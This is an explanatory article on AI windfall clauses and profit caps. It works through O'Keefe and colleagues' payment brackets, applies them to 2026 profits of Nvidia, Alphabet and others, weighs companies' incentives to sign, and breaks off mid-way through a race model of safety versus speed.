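# Windfall clauses and profit caps: promises by AI companies to share extreme wealth

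## What problem are these promises meant to solve?

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a large fraction of everything the world produces in a year. The company makes the promise before it has any such fortune. A profit cap limits each investor's earnings to a fixed multiple of the sum they put in, and anything above that goes to a charity. Both are meant to address the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might make a few companies and their owners richer than anyone in history while other people lose their livelihoods. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a profit cap in 2019 and removed it in October 2025.

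### Why AI might concentrate wealth

Most families live on what their members earn by working. In *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the University of Oxford, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) ask what would happen to those earnings if AI systems could do almost any human task better than people can. Earlier machines destroyed particular jobs, but new kinds of work appeared. If machines could do the new work too, people could be permanently out of work through no fault of their own. People have wrongly predicted the end of human employment many times, as O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede in a shorter paper that preceded the report, also called *The Windfall Clause*. They claim only that this could happen.

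Economists who disagree about this are often disagreeing about one number, the elasticity of substitution. It measures how readily employers swap people for machines when machines get cheaper. O’Keefe and colleagues take the point from work by the economists Philippe Aghion and William Nordhaus. In the standard textbook model,

owners' income ÷ workers' income = c × (M ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where M is the quantity of machines, L the quantity of human labour, σ the elasticity and c a constant. If σ is above 1, piling up machines raises the owners' share of income. If σ is below 1, it raises the workers' share, because human work becomes the scarce ingredient.

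Suppose owners start with 40% of all income and workers with 60%, and the stock of machines quadruples. The owners' share rises to 57% if σ is 2, but falls to 14% if σ is 0.5. Even when σ is 2, wages rise by about 40%, because total output nearly doubles. Evidence that workers' share of income is falling is therefore only weak evidence that their pay is falling. However, the model assumes that the range of tasks machines can do stays fixed. If machines take over tasks that only people could do before, wages can fall, and this is the case O'Keefe and colleagues mainly have in mind.

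A bigger share of income for owners is more of a concern because capital ownership is already concentrated. Taxes correct some of this inequality within countries but much less between them, because governments spend mainly on their own citizens. Poorer countries that hoped to industrialise using cheap labour could also lose that route altogether. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2026 that the AI boom and soaring energy costs were widening economic divides. Because the warning also covers energy costs, it does not isolate the effect of AI.

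The argument also depends on the gains going to a small number of companies. O'Keefe and colleagues give the usual reasons for expecting this in digital industries: large companies have lower costs per customer, products improve as more people use them, and serving one more customer costs little. They add that if an AI system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company active in many fields gains an advantage in each. But economists are far from consensus on this too. If AI skills transfer poorly between fields, each industry could end up with its own monopoly. Systems that learn from less data would also weaken the advantage of companies that hold a lot of it.

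Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Very few companies could match that. Yet price reductions and discounts cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and its operating expenses grew faster than its sales. That is unusual for a business with negligible costs per customer, though some of the computing presumably goes into building new models. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, describes aggressive price cuts at OpenAI, which fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter. Even a few companies can compete hard, and while they do, customers keep much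 of the gain, so a windfall would require a lead that rivals cannot erode.

A company can sign a windfall clause before these disputes are settled. It would owe the large payments only if it earned a fortune, so O'Keefe and colleagues need to show that extreme concentration has a real chance of happening, not that it will.

### Profit, revenue, valuation and world output

Revenue is what customers pay a company over some period. Profit is what remains after costs, and O'Keefe and colleagues measure it before income tax. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so it is in effect investors' collective guess about all its future profits. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Windfall profits are annual profits so large that it makes sense to measure them as a share of GWP, and the usual indicative threshold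 is 1%.

The three company measures can give quite different results for an AI developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss (the shortfall from running the business) of $567 million, and a net loss (after everything else) of $23.3 billion. For the same quarter, Nolan gives a profit of roughly $2.5 billion, a 15% margin, on an "adjusted" basis that leaves out pay in shares and some charitable charges.

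Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year, and $94 billion of that loss came from an accounting adjustment for convertible notes, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the shares gain value, the company owes its lenders something worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Much of the reported loss therefore resulted from investors' optimism about the company. A contract that refers to "profits" without defining them would leave room for disputes over whether to count such losses.

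OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Even the two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026) reports $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. Both valuations use a closing price of about $97, so they must be based on different share counts.

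The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, projects GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. By October the IMF's forecast had passed $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). One per cent is therefore a little under $1.3 trillion a year. (Adjusting for the dollar's greater buying power in poorer countries raises the April projection to $222.8 trillion and the threshold to $2.2 trillion, so a contract has to name its measure.) Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, continued for a full year, would come to $68 billion. Even if all of it were profit, it would have to grow nearly nineteenfold to reach the threshold. The company's valuation already exceeds 1% of GWP, but that compares the price of a whole company with a single year's output. A windfall clause depends on annual profit, and by that measure the leading AI developers are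 far below the threshold.

### Promising before anyone has won

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He proposed a "common good principle", under which such machines should be built only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle would still let a company keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share only the excess among all people. Bostrom thought adopting the clause would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any company could expect to reach the ceiling.

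O'Keefe and colleagues turned the suggestion into a proposal for a contract, first in the 2019 paper and then in the 2020 report. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. They replaced the fixed sum with a share of GWP, so that the threshold would rise as the world economy grew, and they asked for part of the excess rather than all of it, as Bostrom had imagined. They also made the company, or signatory, answerable to a distributor, which is a party to the contract and receives the money. The work had ties to the kind of company the contract was meant to bind, since OpenAI was among the report's funders and O'Keefe's contact address was at OpenAI.

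O'Keefe and colleagues' main argument for signing early is that the expected cost is low. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Under their illustrative formula it would then owe $488 billion a year, which they assume continues forever. Money due decades from now is worth much less today, and at a discount rate of 10% a year they put the present cost of all the payments at $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance leaves $649 million, about 60% more than the drug maker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. The sum looks low. Discounting at exactly 10% from a first payment in 2060 gives a present cost of about $108 billion and an expected cost of $1.1 billion, or some two and a half times Gilead's giving, which a very large company could still afford.

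However, the result is very sensitive to its inputs. If a company in 2026 puts its chance of success at 10% and expects the first payment in 2040, with everything else unchanged, the expected cost rises to about $141 billion. The promise is therefore cheap only while success looks both unlikely and distant, and a company that waits until it is confident of success will face a cost more than a hundred times higher.

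The promise's low cost also limits its value. By the same arithmetic, a promise that costs the company $1 billion is worth about $1 billion to everyone else, which is not much spread over eight billion people. It is more than a modest gift because it works like insurance. The money arrives in the futures in which many people may have lost their wages, when a dollar is worth more to them. O'Keefe and colleagues describe it as a sort of "unemployability insurance".

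O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that companies, governments and the public will agree on better terms while circumstances are calm than after some of them have become enormously rich and others resentful. Before the race is decided, a company does not know whether it will have to pay or will watch a rival take everything, so it has some reason to want terms that are fair to both winner and loser. Afterwards, the winner knows exactly what each concession will cost. But the report also quotes a warning by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn that, in very turbulent conditions, "pre-existing agreements might fray". O'Keefe and colleagues use the passage to show why a cushion against turbulence would be valuable. The warning applies to windfall clauses too, because a company is most likely to try to get out of its promise during the same upheaval that would make the promise matter.

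### Four devices

A windfall clause is one of several ways to share AI wealth with other people. O'Keefe and colleagues treat return caps and shares held by a nonprofit as variants of it, but these and personal pledges work differently enough to discuss separately.

| Device | Who has the duty | What triggers payment | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation above a profit threshold (windfall clause) | The company that signs | Annual profits above a set share of GWP | The distributor |
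| Cap on investors' returns (profit cap) | The company, and investors who accept the terms | An investor's total return reaching the agreed multiple | A charity |
| Charity's shareholding | The company, but only as it would to any shareholder | A dividend, or the charity's sale of its shares | The charity that owns the shares |
| Personal pledge | The person who makes it, often only morally | Whatever event or date the pledge names | Charities, usually of the giver's choosing |

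The trigger is the most important part of these promises. When a profit cap takes effect depends on when each investor bought, not directly on how large the company has become. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. If Anthropic had set the same cap for people who bought in its stock market offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, they would have reached it only when the share price valued the company at $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. In practice, such a cap wouldn't limit late investors. Someone who put in $1 million at the start would reach it at $100 million, which is far too little to call a windfall in this context.

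A charity that owns shares in an AI company gains from ordinary success, without profits having to pass a threshold. But its fraction of the company does not grow when profits become extreme, and it loses money when the share price falls. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares toward a new Public Benefit Fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

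The company's seven co-founders also say they plan to donate 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Because they can give away only what they own, this pledge covers about 7.5% of the company.

### Wealth to which no one has a settled claim

All four devices depend on somebody's consent. If no one agrees to or enacts anything else, the default rule applies. For company profits today, the default is fairly clear, since governments take their taxes and the rest belongs to the shareholders. But AI could also open up wealth that no one has a settled claim to, for instance by making it worthwhile to extract unowned resources in space.

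A default rule for wealth of that kind could forbid anyone to take it until there is wider agreement, let people take it up to a limit, or let them take as much as they can on condition that they share it. A profit cap is a limit that a company and its investors voluntarily accept, and a windfall clause is a duty to share that a company voluntarily accepts. Neither binds a company that has promised nothing.

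## How much would a windfall clause make a company pay?

A windfall clause needs a formula for how much a company owes at a given level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues call this formula the windfall function. They offer one only as an illustration and expect others to improve on it, but they also set out six requirements that any version should meet.

### Six requirements

The formula should be transparent, so that outsiders can work out what a company owes and whether it has paid. Transparency leaves less to dispute, makes a court more likely to enforce the promise and earns the company more credit. The amount owed should also reflect how large the company's profits are relative to the world economy, so O'Keefe and colleagues tie it to gross world product (GWP) in the year the company earns the money. And the payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the unemployment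 and inequality that motivate the clause.

O'Keefe and colleagues also call for "pre-windfall commitment", in which companies pay small sums well before they earn a windfall. This is partly to make the promise easier to enforce, since a company that has paid every year for a decade will struggle to convince a judge that it never meant to be bound. Early payments also give the distributor a reason to settle its procedures while little money is at stake and people can still debate them on their merits.

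Incentive alignment means that a company always ends up with more money if it earns more. If the total amount owed jumped at some profit threshold, a company just below the threshold could gain by holding its profits down, for instance by buying equipment it did not need. Competitiveness means that a signatory can still invest enough to keep up with rivals that have not signed.

A windfall clause should raise an adequate sum while keeping the company competitive, but these goals conflict because the company cannot invest the money it gives away. In their illustration, O'Keefe and colleagues address this by requiring almost no payment until profits are enormous.

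### The brackets

Their formula works like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If P is the company's annual profit before income tax and G is GWP in the same year, then

payment = 1% × (P − 0.001G) + 19% × (P − 0.01G) + 30% × (P − 0.1G)

where any term in parentheses that comes out negative counts as zero. The percentages are the steps from one rate to the next. Above 1% of GWP the first two terms together make 20%, and above 10% all three make 50%.

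With GWP at $128 trillion, roughly the IMF's October forecast for 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit | Payment per person alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.28 trillion | $11.5 billion | 0.9% | $1.40 |
| 2% | $2.56 trillion | $268 billion | 10% | $32 |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 18% | $280 |
| 20% | $25.6 trillion | $8.7 trillion | 34% | $1,050 |

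A company that has just reached the windfall threshold gives away less than 1% of its profits. If its profits then double, its payment grows 23-fold.

In their estimate of the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits.

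Whether $488 billion a year is enough depends on what it is for. A distributor that spent it on preventing malaria could do an enormous amount of good. Shared equally among ten billion people, it is about $49 each. As "unemployability insurance" for people who have lost their wages, the payments would be very small unless the distributor paid only a small part of the world's population. Under these brackets, payments start to resemble an income for everyone only when one company's profits approach a fifth of world output.

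O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that companies already know. The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. They describe the result as a second layer of taxation and leave open how it should interact with existing taxes. Under the American rules they cite, a company can deduct donations only up to 10% of its taxable income. The windfall payment passes that limit when profits reach about 1.9% of GWP. A company earning 10% of GWP and paying American corporate tax at 21% would pay about 37% of its profits in tax and windfall payments combined.

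They find it hard to imagine profits above 10% of GWP. To earn that much, even at a profit margin of 20%, which they consider unusually high, a company would need sales worth half of GWP. But margins in AI can be much higher. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, had an operating margin of 67% in its latest quarter. At that margin, the company would need sales of about 15% of GWP, which is still about $19 trillion a year.

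### The most profitable companies of 2026

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of only one company with profits above 0.1% of GWP, the Saudi state oil company Aramco. It earned $111.1 billion after tax in 2018, according to Protothema's *The Most Profitable Companies in the World (infographic)* (2019). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts that year's GWP at $87.2 trillion, so Aramco would have owed about $240 million on those profits. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned around 0.06% of GWP.

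By 2026 several technology companies were earning more than the threshold of 0.1% of GWP, which is now $128 billion a year. Nvidia reported operating income of $63.7 billion in its second fiscal quarter and $77.5 billion in its third, which ended on 25 October, and these two quarters together exceed the threshold for a full year. Operating income only approximates income before tax, because it leaves out interest and investment gains. If Nvidia repeated its third quarter for a whole year, it would earn $310 billion and owe $1.8 billion. The actual amounts for the coming year could be higher, since the company expects revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

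Published rankings give profit after tax for the other companies. Bursa's *Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple* lists results for the twelve months to the end of May 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $160.2 billion, Microsoft $125.2 billion and Apple $122.6 billion. To estimate profit before tax, the table assumes that income tax took a fifth of it, but all three companies would owe something at any tax rate above 5%. Alphabet's profit exceeds the threshold even after tax.

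| Company | Annual profit before tax | Share of GWP | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $310 billion (latest quarter × 4) | 0.24% | $1.8 billion |
| Alphabet | about $200 billion | 0.16% | $0.7 billion |
| Microsoft | about $157 billion | 0.12% | $0.3 billion |
| Apple | about $153 billion | 0.12% | $0.25 billion |

Amazon and Meta would still owe nothing. Company Financials' *Most profitable US companies by net income* lists their latest annual profits as $77.7 billion and $60.5 billion after tax, which leaves both below the threshold on the same assumption. Aramco would probably owe about $0.6 billion. InvestmentNews' *12 most profitable businesses for long-term investors* puts its recent annual profit at $95.6 billion after tax, but Saudi Arabia taxes oil income at around half, so its profit before tax is probably about $190 billion.

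If all five companies had signed, they would together owe less than $4 billion a year, or under 50 cents for each person alive. Nvidia's annual payment would be about as much as it returned to its shareholders every six days last quarter. O'Keefe and colleagues intended payments at this level of profit to be small, because their purpose is to test the payment process. Several companies are now profitable enough to run that test.

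But the test may not last as long as O'Keefe and colleagues expected. They thought a company was unlikely to move quickly from the zero bracket to the 20% bracket, so a signatory would have plenty of time to practise. Nvidia's operating income rose 115% in a year. At that rate, a company would go from 0.1% of GWP to 1% in a little over three years, and Nvidia itself would need about two more years. Growth like this rarely lasts, but a windfall looks less remote now than it did in 2020.

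Of the four companies in the table, Nvidia sells chips and the other three had large businesses before the current AI boom. If only the specialist AI developers signed a clause, they would owe nothing in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported operating losses for the third quarter.

### What annual profit misses

A developer that reinvests everything can stay below the threshold for as long as it likes. Accountants deduct most research spending in the year it happens, including researchers' pay and the computing that goes into training new models. Suppose a developer sells $3 trillion of services in a year, spends $500 billion on providing them and puts $2.4 trillion into building its next generation of systems. It reports a profit of $100 billion and owes nothing. (Data centres reduce profits more slowly, because accountants spread their cost over the years of use.)

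In principle this only postpones the payment. If the research succeeds, later profits will be larger and fall into a higher bracket. But the company can keep reinvesting for decades while it gains power over the economy and its shareholders get rich by selling their shares. O'Keefe and colleagues were worried about these concentrations of wealth and influence.

A clause could also make companies invest too little. In a comment on *FHI Report*, the forum post announcing the proposal, a former equity analyst writing as Larks described a project that returns 20% a year before tax. After corporate tax at about 25% and a payment at 50%, only 5% remains, which is probably too little to justify the risk. The 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP, and at the 20% rate the same project would still return 11%. O'Keefe replied that the clause would discourage innovation somewhat but that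 its benefits probably outweigh this.

The objection matters most for a company about to become very large, because the jump in rates penalises the investment that would carry it over the threshold. When a company already in the 20% bracket spends a dollar on research, its payment falls by 20 cents, so the distributor in effect bears a fifth of the cost and later takes a fifth of the return. A company in the 1% bracket saves only one cent on that dollar, but will owe 20 cents of each dollar the research earns once it reaches the 20% bracket.

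Companies owe far less when profits are spread among several of them. If four AI companies each earned 0.9% of GWP, or $1.15 trillion, they would together earn 3.6% of everything the world produces and owe a total of $41 billion. A single company with the same total profit would owe $677 billion. This difference has some justification, because four companies may compete with one another and pass on more of the gains to customers. But they would have earned these profits despite any competition, and the same wealthy people could own shares in all four. The brackets also let a company owe less by splitting into separately owned parts, even if it hides no profits in subsidiaries.

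Gains that a company holds as assets may never show up as profit, because accountants generally do not record a gain when a company builds something valuable for its own use. A developer could own an AI system worth trillions of dollars and report little profit until it sold the system or its output. The same would be true of a company that used AI to acquire unclaimed resources, such as minerals in space, and kept them for later. Investors would still see the value and bid up the company's shares.

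Estimates of GWP also change. An earlier forecast by the IMF (2025) put output for 2026 at $123.6 trillion, and the October 2026 forecast is more than $4 trillion higher. This revision alone would cut the bill of a company in the 20% bracket by about $8 billion. The choice of year can matter too. Microsoft's profit for its latest full financial year in the Company Financials ranking was $101.8 billion after tax, which implies about $127 billion before tax. That is above 0.1% of GWP for 2025 but just below 0.1% for 2026. A contract can remove this ambiguity by naming a published figure and a date.

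A GWP that grows because of AI is much harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues took their $268 trillion figure from a forecast by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and they acknowledge that output could be higher if the forecast leaves out advanced AI. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion, the company's $5 trillion profit would be 0.93% of GWP, below the windfall threshold, and its payment would fall from $488 billion to $45 billion.

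This follows from scale-sensitivity, and it would be reasonable if everyone shared in the growth, since a richer world needs the company's money less. But GWP is a total and does not show who receives the income. If output doubled while most people's wages fell, the payments would shrink by nine-tenths even as the need for them rose. A formula could avoid this by using a forecast of GWP made before the AI boom, or by tying the threshold to typical household income. Either would be harder to agree on than a published GWP figure.

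### Other versions

O'Keefe and colleagues consider market value an especially promising alternative to profit. Market value reflects reinvestment and many of the gains held as assets, and managers cannot push it down without angering shareholders. But they note that a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

If the same brackets were applied to market value, Anthropic would owe about $15 billion at the lower of the two valuations reported after its first day of trading and $105 billion at the higher. The larger payment would exceed a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. The contract would have to specify exactly which shares count. It would also need different rates, or payments only when the value reached a new high. Otherwise, the company would owe on the same value every year.

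Market values also swing widely. In PwC's *Global Top 100 companies 2026* (2026), Nvidia's value is up 60% on the year, while application software companies are down 25%. A company could make a payment based on its market value during a boom and then lose most of that value.

Paying in shares would solve the cash problem. If Anthropic gave the distributor $105 billion in new shares, they would make up about 6% of the company, close to the 5% it is already putting toward its Public Benefit Fund. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest either issuing shares to a nonprofit once the company passes a threshold or giving the nonprofit contingent convertible bonds. These are loans to the company that the holder can exchange for shares only if a stated event happens, in this case a windfall.

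Larks doubted that paying in shares instead of cash makes much difference. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1 billion in shares can cancel the effect by buying back the same amount, so shareholders bear the same cost either way. That is right on the day of payment, but a distributor that keeps its shares gains or loses with the company afterwards. It would benefit even if the company reinvested everything from then on. However, shares do not help if the company only has to issue them after reporting a windfall profit and it never reports one.

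A fixed block of shares also brings back the jump that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid. Suppose a nonprofit receives 10% of a company as soon as profits reach 1% of GWP. If the company is worth ten times its annual profits, the other shareholders immediately lose $1.28 trillion, a full year's profit. They would have a strong incentive to keep profits just below the threshold. Issuing the shares in many small steps would reduce the problem.

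Selling shares to new investors after signing creates another difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving new shares a better claim to windfall profits than the distributor has, so that signing does not deter investors. Larks considered a version in which new shares are exempt from the clause. Under that version, if a company has 80 shares when it signs and then issues ten more, the top rate falls from 50% to 44.4% of its profits. A start-up that signs early and raises money many times could end up with the clause covering about 1% of its shares, and it could then buy those back.

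O'Keefe responded that, according to feedback after the report came out, the best option was probably "super-junior" equity. The company would issue these shares when it signs the clause and put them in a trust. Because their holder is paid last, after everyone else has received a great deal, they would be worth very little at first. This would give the distributor property instead of a promise of future donations. The terms would still have to state how much the other shareholders receive first, and whether that amount rises each time the company issues more shares.

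Under the brackets, the total bill already rises smoothly, but the rate on the next dollar jumps from 1% to 20%. A gradual curve would remove the incentive to stop earning at that point, though O'Keefe and colleagues note that outsiders might find it harder to follow. It would not fix the bigger problem of timing. A company that earns 1% of GWP in each of two years owes $23 billion in total, while one that earns 2% in the first year and nothing in the second owes $268 billion. Averaging profits over several years would treat the two companies alike.

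O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest easier terms for companies that are more likely to earn a windfall, so that the expected cost of signing is about the same for every company. This might persuade a leading developer to sign, but the companies most likely to earn a windfall would then owe less than others on the same profits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a more radical change, in who receives the money. It models two rival developers who may each release a dangerous system early for fear that the other will win everything. Sharing the prize equally would remove this reason for haste, and the paper presents a windfall clause as a way to arrange that. But O'Keefe and colleagues' clause pays a distributor and gives the losing company nothing. Even if it paid the loser, the split would still be unequal, because the winner would keep two-thirds of its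 profits if they equalled 20% of GWP and nearly all of them if they equalled 1%. When a commenter on the forum post suggested that companies insure one another's shareholders in a similar way, O'Keefe warned of problems with antitrust law.

A threshold for the whole economy would deal with profits spread over many companies. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) sets one for public revenue, based on funding a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). That threshold is meant for governments, which can tax every company, whereas a windfall clause binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories could still imitate it by basing the rate on their combined profits. The four companies that each earn 0.9% of GWP would then owe $677 billion together instead of $41 billion. But each company's bill would rise whenever a rival did well, and boards seem unlikely to agree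 to that.

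## Why would a company sign, and what would signing do to competition?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing a windfall clause would win a company goodwill, help it recruit researchers and make governments less likely to seize it or tax it heavily. They call this an empirical prediction. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries, and from companies that were already spending money on good works.

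### What a company would gain

To support the argument about goodwill, they cite Marc Orlitzky and colleagues, who pooled earlier studies and found that companies with better records of social responsibility tend to earn more. The influence runs both ways, because companies with more money can afford more good works. They also cite David Vogel, who thinks responsibility pays only for some companies, chiefly those that build their brand on it and those that activists are likely to target. AI developers with famous products could well belong to that group.

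O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing a windfall clause as a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, but their main argument to companies is that signing is cheap. A clause costs a company almost nothing for years, and customers who notice this have little reason to think better of the company for signing.

The figures for recruitment are more striking. Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found that executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned about 30% more than executives elsewhere. Neither study looked at AI researchers or at promises to share money that may never exist, and companies with good and bad reputations differ in many other ways.

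Still, some people in AI care about giving. Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating shares and have pledged an estimated $23 billion. But the company adds up to three shares for every share an employee pledges, and a windfall clause offers no such incentive.

Protection from governments could be worth far more to a company than goodwill or cheaper recruitment, because its value grows with the windfall. If one company became enormously rich while many people lost their jobs, voters would press governments to tax it or take it over. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore compare signing with that outcome rather than with keeping the whole windfall. Suppose a company faces a 30% chance of losing its whole windfall to a government, and signing costs it 10% of the windfall. Signing would leave the company better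 off on average if it cut the chance of seizure to below about 22%.

The evidence that a promise could do this is thin. It comes largely from writing about mining and oil companies, which often fund local projects to stay on good terms with their hosts. O'Keefe and colleagues also describe the Belgian company Union Minière, which made huge profits from uranium in the Congo while the atomic bomb was being developed. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in 1946, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The episode gives no evidence that giving money away would have protected the company.

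A windfall clause does not bind governments, so a company could pay the distributor and still face a heavy tax. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge a tension in their argument, because they expect public anger to lead to harsh policies but also expect a very rich company to be good at blocking taxes. A company confident that it can block taxes does not need a windfall clause to protect it from them.

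### What signing would cost

To reach their estimate of $649 million for the expected cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues multiply each future payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The usual method at a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1, because money invested at 10% grows by a factor of 1.1 each year. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a rate of 11.1%, and the difference compounds over 41 years. With the usual method,

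expected cost = p × A × 11 ÷ 1.1^T

where p is the chance of a windfall, A the annual payment and T the number of years until the first payment. The 11 is the value, when payments begin, of receiving $1 immediately and $1 every year after that forever. The first row of the table is the 2020 example, with payments of $488 billion a year, and the other rows change the chance and the date:

| Chance of a windfall | First payment in | Expected cost today |
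|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 years | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | 41 years | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 5 years | $33 billion |
| 10% | 5 years | $333 billion |

Bringing the payments forward raises the cost 31-fold, and the higher chance raises it another tenfold. The cost also depends on the discount rate, which O'Keefe and colleagues set at 10% because that is roughly what internet software companies pay for capital. At 5%, the cost in the top row would be about $14 billion.

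A company with prospects good enough to make signing cost $333 billion would also be worth a great deal. Under the illustrative windfall function and 2026's GWP, a company would owe $488 billion on profits of about $3.7 trillion. A 10% chance of earning that much every year, starting in five years, is worth about $2.5 trillion before tax. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in its stock market offering, so they evidently think such profits are less likely or further away.

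At that level of profit, the clause takes about 13% of the windfall's value, however likely or distant the windfall is. If investors valued a $1.5 trillion company only for its chance of such a windfall, signing would reduce the company's value by about $200 billion. The loss would be much smaller if most of its value came from ordinary business.

For a leading developer in 2026, then, signing is no longer close to free. Waiting makes it more expensive, since the cost rises by 10% a year as the payments get closer, even if the company's chances never improve. (The size of the cost also bears on whether directors may lawfully sign.)

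### The likeliest winners have the most reason to refuse

The clause is prone to adverse selection. Goodwill and easier recruitment are worth roughly the same to a company whether or not it later earns a windfall, but the expected cost of signing rises in proportion to its chance of earning one. If those benefits are worth $10 billion and payments of $488 billion a year would start in 14 years, a company gains from signing only if it puts its chance of a windfall below about 0.7%. The signatories would then be companies that will almost certainly never owe much.

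O'Keefe and colleagues concede that managers, because they have duties to their shareholders, should be less willing to sign the more likely a windfall is in the near future. They say this in response to the worry that signing would mark a company as a future giant and attract hostile politicians. A signature is therefore evidence that the company does not expect to become a giant. That may reassure politicians, but it also means that the clause will tend to miss the companies it is meant for.

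Proponents of windfall clauses urge companies to sign early, when the expected cost is low, but this works only while no company has a clear prospect of winning. For a company that already expects to win, the goodwill from signing is worth less than the expected payments, so the decision depends on whether signing really protects it from government intervention.

### What investors would do

Signing could also make it harder to raise money, because a developer that has not signed can offer new investors higher returns than an otherwise identical one that has. O'Keefe and colleagues find this especially worrying because the companies willing to sign may be the more public-spirited ones, and the clause would then help their rivals win.

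Paying the distributor in non-voting shares that rank behind those of new investors, as they suggest, makes it easier to raise money but does not remove the cost of the clause. Suppose a company raises $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion afterwards, so the new investors get 10% of it. If a clause lowers the company's value by 13%, the new investors will want 11.5% instead. If the company exempts their shares from the clause, they will accept 10% again. Either way, they receive shares worth $100 billion, and the earlier shareholders, including the founders, bear the whole cost of the clause.

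Anthropic's stock market offering is some evidence that investors will tolerate a modest commitment. Although its Public Benefit Fund held a 5% stake, the company sold new shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The shares might have sold for more without the fund. Investors can also price a fixed 5% stake much more easily than an open-ended claim on extreme profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives for investors.

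### A model of the race

So far, signing looks like a cost that a company accepts for uncertain benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that companies could gain from the clause itself, because it would make them less reckless. The paper adds a windfall clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

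In this model, several companies compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0.5, a company regards a rival's safe victory as half as bad as a disaster.

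Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can keep its position only if losing is at least as good for the runner-up, so the safest level it can afford is

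s = Δ ÷ e

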